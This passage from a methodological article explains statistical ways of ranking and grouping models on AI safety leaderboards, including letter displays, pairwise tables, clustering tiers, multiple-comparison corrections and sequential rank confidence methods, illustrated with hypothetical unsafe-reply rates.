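Some researchers list the groups instead of drawing bars. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. They listed every group in which no two methods differed significantly and to which no other method could be added (a maximal clique), and reported the top groups as shortlists of competitive methods. Each group corresponds to one letter in a compact letter display. For A to E, the top group would be A and B.

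A shortlist is convenient for choosing a model, but it depends heavily on the correction for multiple comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct their main tests. When they added Holm's correction, the top groups in their main results kept all their members, but some methods they had left out could no longer be excluded. On a safety leaderboard, the uncorrected shortlist would wrongly exclude some companies' models.

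#### A line for every undecided pair

The IBM software by Ackerman and colleagues draws a graph with a separate line for each undecided pair of systems, so the graph stays correct when standard errors are unequal. The height of each point shows the system's average score.

The lines get thicker as the p-value rises. The lines for A–B and C–D, each pair 3 points apart, would therefore be thicker than the line for B–C, which are 4 points apart. This softens the sharp cut-off of letters but makes Lenth's complaint about them more serious, because the pairs with the least evidence of a difference get the thickest lines. Ackerman and colleagues themselves describe the members of a clique as having "statistically similar performance", which is the misreading that the lines encourage.

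They acknowledge that the graph gets cluttered when it has many lines, and Contreras's 20 models would need about 159. The software can list the overlapping cliques instead, which gives a result close to a letter display. When they compared 15 systems on code completion, every pair differed significantly, so the graph would have no lines and a plain ranking would have been enough.

### Tables of every pair

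A full table gives the measured difference and the p-value for each pair. These are the gaps for A to E in percentage points, with adjusted p-values in brackets, again assuming Tukey's procedure and many prompts:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 (0.65) | 7 (0.013) | 10 (<0.001) | 17 (<0.001) |
| **B** | | 4 (0.36) | 7 (0.013) | 14 (<0.001) |
| **C** | | | 3 (0.65) | 10 (<0.001) |
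| **D** | | | | 7 (0.013) |

The table can also give the 95% interval for each difference, such as −2 to 10 points for B and C. Readers can work out the letters, rank intervals and shared ranks from this table, but they can't recover the p-values from the letters.

A full table gets long because it needs a cell for every pair of models, which comes to 990 cells for the 45 models in the Arena table. Even the person who ran the tests can miss something in a long table, as Contreras did in one with only 45 rows.

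Colour helps to some extent. Ackerman and colleagues print a heat map with a row for each pair of systems and a column for each measure. A cell stays white if the two systems don't differ significantly on that measure, and otherwise is red or blue to show which did better. A row with both colours means that each system did better on at least one measure. On a safety leaderboard, such a row could show that one model gives fewer dangerous answers than its rival but also refuses more harmless requests. Ackerman and colleagues warn that the heat map becomes unwieldy as the number of pairs grows.

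They also adapted a plot from emmeans that puts each pair of systems at its p-value on a horizontal axis and joins the two with a vertical line. Pairs just above and just below the cut-off therefore appear side by side.

### Tiers from clustering

Tiers are the easiest format to read, but even the best tier list for A to E, shown in the first table, gets one pair wrong. Evaluators who want tiers often use a clustering method instead of searching for the list with the fewest errors.

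Scott–Knott clustering (1974) sorts the models by score and finds the cut that makes the averages of the two resulting groups differ most, allowing for the size of each group. If that difference is statistically significant, the method makes the cut and repeats the process within each group. It stops when no further cut is significant.

With the same standard error as before, the method treats A to E as follows:

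1. It first cuts between C and D, which gives ABC and DE.
2. It cuts ABC into AB and C.
3. It cuts DE into D and E.
4. It leaves A and B together.

The tiers are therefore AB, C, D and E. A and B share a tier but C and D do not, although both pairs are 3 points apart with the same standard error. The method never compares C with D directly, and its first cut fell between them because E's high unsafe rate put D in the lower group.

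Without E on the leaderboard, the first cut would have fallen between B and C, and C and D would have stayed together. The developer of D could reasonably object that its model lost a place because of E's bad result. Scott–Knott may still be useful for a rough summary of a long list, but a tier boundary doesn't show that the models on either side differ.

### Which format suits which question?

Readers use a leaderboard to answer different questions, so an evaluator may need more than one format. One table can hold the scores, letters and rank intervals, and the full matrix of pairwise test results can go in an appendix or a downloadable file. Auditors need the matrix to check whether the letters match the tests, and the verdict on every prompt to check the tests themselves.

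| Reader's question | Most useful format | Answer for A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Which models could be the safest? | Rank intervals that start at 1 | A or B |
| Which one should I pick today? | Scores with the probability of being best | A, with a 91% chance of being the safest |
| How badly could this model rank? | Rank interval | C could be fourth |
| Did the test separate these two models? | Letters | A and C yes, B and C no |
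| How large could the gap be? | Differences with confidence intervals | B and C: from −2 to 10 points |
| Are these two models close enough to swap? | Equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand | Not shown for A and B within 3 points |
| Did the evaluator run the tests correctly? | Full matrix and the verdict on every prompt | Ten p-values to recalculate |

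## What happens to the letters as a leaderboard grows?

Evaluators add rows to their leaderboards as companies release new models. A new row can change the letters beside models already on the list, even without new data on those models.

### How new models change old letters

Sometimes only the names of the letters change. Suppose a sixth model, F, joins models A to E and gives no unsafe replies. F differs significantly from B but not from A, so F and A need a letter in common. F is now the safest model, so that letter is "a", and every old letter moves down one place:

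| Model | Unsafe rate | Letters before | Letters after F joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | | a |
| A | 4% | a | ab |
| B | 7% | ab | bc |
| C | 11% | bc | cd |
| D | 14% | c | d |
| E | 21% | d | e |

The ten test results among A to E are the same as before. But anyone who remembers that B used to have an "a" will probably think B has become less safe.

New models can also change the results themselves, because the correction for multiple comparisons gets stricter. In Tukey's procedure, the multiplier q rises with the number of models. With large samples, and if the error in each score stays the same, the gap between A and C (7 points) fares as follows:

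| Models | Pairs | q | Smallest significant gap | Adjusted p-value for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.86 | 6.0 points | 0.013 |
| 20 | 190 | 5.01 | 7.8 points | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 6.08 | 9.5 points | 0.80 |

A and C differ significantly on a board of five models but not on a board of 20. B and D are also 7 points apart, as are D and E, so those pairs lose their significance too. The groups among the original five become ABC, BCD and DE, and E, which used to differ from every other model, now shares a letter with D. The last p-value, for 100 models, means that if all of them were equally safe, the best and worst scores would still be at least 7 points apart about 80% of the time.

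The evidence about A and C is the same in all three rows, but as the leaderboard grows, the guarantee has to cover 190 or 4,950 pairs instead of ten. Covering more pairs requires a stricter test, which doesn't help a reader who only cares about A and C.

The threshold also depends on which models join, because Tukey's procedure pools the variation in all the models' results. The 6-point threshold for A to E corresponds to about 400 independent prompts per model. If 15 models with unsafe rates of 2% join, the pooled variation falls and the threshold drops to about 4.9 points, even though q is higher. If the 15 models instead have unsafe rates of 40%, the threshold rises to about 11.3 points.

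Holm's procedure with McNemar's test avoids the pooling, since each p-value depends on only two models. Adding models can then remove significant differences between old ones but never create them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can create them. Suppose five models give ten p-values, and one pair has the fourth smallest, 0.028. The six larger p-values are all above 0.1. The threshold for the fourth is 0.02, so that pair's difference is not significant. A very unsafe sixth model then adds five tiny p-values. The 0.028 is now the ninth smallest of 15, where the threshold is 0.03, so the difference becomes significant.

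The effect is substantial on a board of realistic size. AIMS's *XSTest*, a catalogue page for HELM Safety data, lists 81 models on 450 prompts, giving 3,240 pairs of models. Under Holm's procedure, the first pair needs at least 17 discordant prompts to be significant, compared with 13 on a board of 20 models. At the 17-prompt threshold, a model with no wrong answers can't be separated from one with 16.

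### Keeping old results stable

An evaluator who expects the board to reach 100 models can use the multiplier for 100 from the start. The correction then never gets stricter, but the five-model board starts with a threshold of 9.5 points instead of 6. Lowering the threshold to 6 points would take about two and a half times as many prompts.

Another option is to divide the 5% error rate among releases in advance. The pairs in the first release might get half of it, the new pairs in the second release a quarter, and so on. The total stays below 5%, and earlier decisions don't change. But models added later face stricter tests, so a weak model that arrives late is more likely to share a letter with a good one. A safety leaderboard should not reward developers for submitting weak models late.

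A fixed reference set avoids this. The evaluator chooses, say, ten well-known models, tests all 45 pairs among them, and compares each newcomer only with those ten. A board of 100 models then needs 945 tests instead of 4,950. If each newcomer's ten comparisons have their own 5% error rate, later arrivals don't affect them. But newcomers are never compared with each other, so two of them can't appear in the same letter display.

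The simplest version compares every other model with one baseline. With A as the baseline on a board of 20, there are 19 tests and the Bonferroni threshold is a gap of about 6.6 points, so the difference between A and C is significant again. With 100 models, the threshold is about 7.7 points and the difference is not significant. These tests can't produce letters, which require comparing every pair, but the board can mark each model as safer than the baseline, less safe, or not shown to differ. The evaluator has to choose the baseline before seeing the scores, so it can't be whichever model is currently first.

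An evaluator who prefers to recalculate everything should at least date each release and print the number of models and the threshold beside the letters. Readers can then tell whether a letter changed because of new data or because the list got longer.

### How many letters a long table needs

If one threshold applies to every pair, a display never has more letter groups than models. Each group is a run of consecutive models in the ranking, and no two groups start at the same model, because the shorter run would lie inside the longer one.

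A table can be unreadable even within that limit. If 100 models have unsafe rates spaced 0.4 points apart and the threshold is 9.5 points, each group contains 24 neighbouring models. This produces 77 groups, and a model in the middle of the table has 24 letters. Sweeping would remove many of the repeats, but all 77 letters would still be needed, because each is the only one shared by the first and last models in its group. Lowercase and capital letters together provide only 52.

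Without a single threshold, the number of letters can exceed the number of models. A display of n models can need up to n²/4 letters, according to a theorem from the 1960s that Gramm and colleagues applied to letter displays. This worst case occurs when the models split into two equal halves and each model can be told apart from every other model in its own half but from none in the other half. No three models can then share a letter, so every undecided pair needs its own. Six models would need nine letters, and 100 would need 2,500. This pattern is very unlikely on a real leaderboard, though the ring of four treatments described earlier is a small example.

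Readers rarely need the whole table. Deleting rows from a correct display leaves it correct, because the deletion doesn't change whether any remaining pair shares a letter. A website could let a buyer select eight models and show only the letters needed to compare them. It should keep the test results from the full board, because rerunning the tests on eight hand-picked models would weaken the correction for multiple comparisons after the buyer had seen the scores.

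### Finding the fewest letters

Choosing letters amounts to covering the graph of undecided pairs with cliques. Using as few cliques as possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every graph.

The task is easy with a single threshold because the resulting graphs are all chordal, meaning that any ring of four or more points has a line cutting across it. Hüffner (2007) notes in *Algorithms and Experiments for Parameterized Approaches to Hard Graph Problems* that fast algorithms exist for chordal graphs. The difficulty therefore matters only when standard errors differ, for example with paired tests.

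For those cases, Gramm and colleagues compared three algorithms, including Piepho's insert-and-absorb and clique-growing, which works in the opposite direction. Clique-growing starts as if every pair differed significantly, then takes the undecided pairs one at a time and builds groups to cover them. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of treatments, whereas insert-and-absorb can take exponential time. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the fewest letters.

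The third algorithm, a search tree, always finds the minimum but can also be exponentially slow. Hüffner, who designed it, describes these steps:

1. If an undecided pair belongs to only one maximal clique (a clique that no other model can join), make that clique a letter group.
2. If two models match each other and exactly the same other models, treat them as one and give them the same letters at the end.
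3. Choose a pair that no letter covers yet. Try each maximal clique that contains it as the next letter group, and return to step 1 each time.
4. If every attempt uses up the permitted number of letters, permit one more and start again.

The first two steps often shrink the problem a great deal before any guessing begins. Gramm and colleagues ran all three algorithms on results from crop trials:

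| Trial | Treatments | Insert-and-absorb | Clique-growing | Search tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triticale | 17 | 5 letters | 5 letters | 5 letters |
| Rapeseed | 74 | 29 letters (0.15 s) | 27 letters (0.03 s) | 25 letters (0.35 s) |
| Wheat | 124 | 56 letters (1.93 s) | 50 letters (0.20 s) | 49 letters (4.00 s) |

The slowest run took four seconds on a 2007 computer, so computing time is no obstacle for a leaderboard of about 100 models. The choice of algorithm affects how many letters the table uses. Insert-and-absorb used 56 letters on the wheat trial, where 49 would have been enough, but a reader would struggle with 49 almost as much.

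### Testing again after every update

Adding prompts creates a different problem from adding models. Evaluators often grade replies in batches, check the standings after each batch, and stop when the order looks clear. Each check is another chance for a false difference to appear, and an evaluator who stops at the first decisive result is likely to stop on a false one. Each new edition of a leaderboard also adds a chance of a false difference. If all the models were equally safe and an evaluator tested them on fresh prompts every month at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false difference within a year would be about 46%.

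Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured this effect in a simulation of six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. They applied Holm's correction at 5% and looked at the results 200 times along the way. At least one false statement appeared in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and 51% with a paired z-test. With a single planned look, the same procedures produced false statements in 3% to 4% of runs.

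The paper's own method gives every model a set of possible ranks. It guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that every set contains its model's true rank at every look, so the evaluator can check after every prompt and stop for any reason. The guarantee holds for any dependence between the models' scores. In runs with all 200 looks, the method was wrong 1.6% of the time.

#### Betting on one model against another

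For each ordered pair of models, the method follows imaginary gamblers who bet that the first model is safer than the second:

1. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of it on every prompt. The default fractions run from 3% to 50%.
2. If only the second model fails on a prompt, the gambler wins the stake. If only the first fails, the gambler loses it. Otherwise nothing happens.
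3. The evidence for the pair is the average capital of its gamblers.

If the first model isn't really safer, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the average capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

With M models, the simplest correction raises the target from 20 to 20 × M(M − 1), which is 7,600 for 20 models. Khosravi and Huo's exact version does somewhat better. It lists every ordering of the models, including ties, and removes an ordering once the bets that should fail under it have made too much money on average. It declares one model better than another when every remaining ordering ranks it higher. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so larger leaderboards need integer programming or a faster shortcut that may find fewer differences.

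This freedom makes it much harder to tell models apart on a small safety benchmark. In the example with 500 shared prompts, model A alone failed on 5 and model B alone on 20. If the prompts are a sample from a wider population, the average capital behind "A is safer" ends at about 27. That is below the 40 that the simple correction requires for just two models, although McNemar's test gave p = 0.004. On a board of 20 models, the requirement rises to 7,600. With the default stakes, a pair needs 26 discordant prompts to reach it even if they all favor the same model, twice as many as under Holm's procedure.

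#### Results on 20 and 395 models

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on capability benchmarks, which have more prompts and far more wrong answers. They used results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and revealed the questions in 50 random orders. These are the shares of real differences that the method had established:

| Benchmark | Questions | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20, at the end | All 395, halfway | All 395, at the end |
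|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 99% | 86% | 99.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 96% | 78% | 98.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 82% | 48% | 97.0% |

The larger board does better because most of its pairs of models are far apart. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, nearly all of the top 20 models would have had the same letters.

The figures for the end of each benchmark are less impressive than they look, because they concern only the order of the models on those exact questions, which is certain once every question has been asked. Holm's procedure, which treats the questions as a sample, established only 88% of the differences among all 395 models on the complete MMLU. The halfway figures, where the two methods are close (86% and 83%), are more relevant to a buyer who cares about similar prompts outside the benchmark.

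The method also lets an evaluator stop testing a model early. Finding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full set of answers, because a few hundred questions were enough to rule out most models.

#### Could these results produce letters?

Khosravi and Huo report ranks and tiers, but letters can also be built from their method because it lists the pairs in which one model is established as better. Marking those pairs "yes" and all others "no" gives the matrix that insert-and-absorb needs. The method's guarantee also applies to the letters, so there is at least a 95% chance that they won't separate two equally safe models at any look. Once two models have no letter in common, they never share one again.

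But if the evaluator stops testing some models early, many pairs will share letters only because nobody finished comparing them, and the caption would need to explain this.

The method doesn't solve the problem of new models. Khosravi and Huo require the list of models to be fixed before any data arrive, because adding a model changes every possible ordering. They mention dividing the error rate among future models as a possible solution, but haven't worked it out. The evaluator must also put a fixed benchmark's prompts in random order and can't choose the next prompt based on earlier results, so the method can't be used with attackers who adapt to a model's replies.

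### Several benchmarks at once

Leaderboards also grow by adding benchmarks. HELM Safety has five, and an evaluator could give each benchmark its own column of letters or assign one set of letters to the average score.

The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 20 models take five benchmarks, and the difference between any two models has a standard error of 1.5 points on each. With the Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs, the smallest significant gap is about 5.5 points on one benchmark and 2.5 points on the average of all five, if the errors are independent:

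| Difference between two models | Letters for each benchmark | Letters for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points in the same direction on all five | shared on all five | none shared |
| 8 points on one, 8 points the other way on another, none on the rest | none shared on two | shared |

Separate columns don't show the small but consistent lead in the first row. The average doesn't show the second pattern, which is common in safety testing. A model that refuses more of everything will do better on harmful requests and worse on XSTest's harmless ones, and its average may match that of a model that refuses less. A buyer choosing between the two would want to know which one refuses more.

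The error in an average also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If a benchmark with 100 prompts and one with 450 count equally, and models fail on both at similar rates, the smaller one contributes more than four-fifths of the error variance. Adding a small, noisy benchmark can therefore give a shared letter to models that the larger benchmark alone would separate. If the five benchmarks are meant to represent all kinds of harm, the evaluator has a sample of only five results per model, and the independent errors assumed above leave out most of the uncertainty.

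Separate columns need their own correction. With a 5% error rate in each of five columns, the chance of a false difference somewhere in the table can be as high as 25%. Using 1% per column brings that maximum back to 5%. On a board of 20 models, this raises the required gap by roughly a tenth, from about 3.65 standard errors to 4.04, which seems reasonable for a table that shows where two models differ. A sixth column for the average would pick up small leads that are consistent across columns, but it would make the test in the other five slightly stricter.
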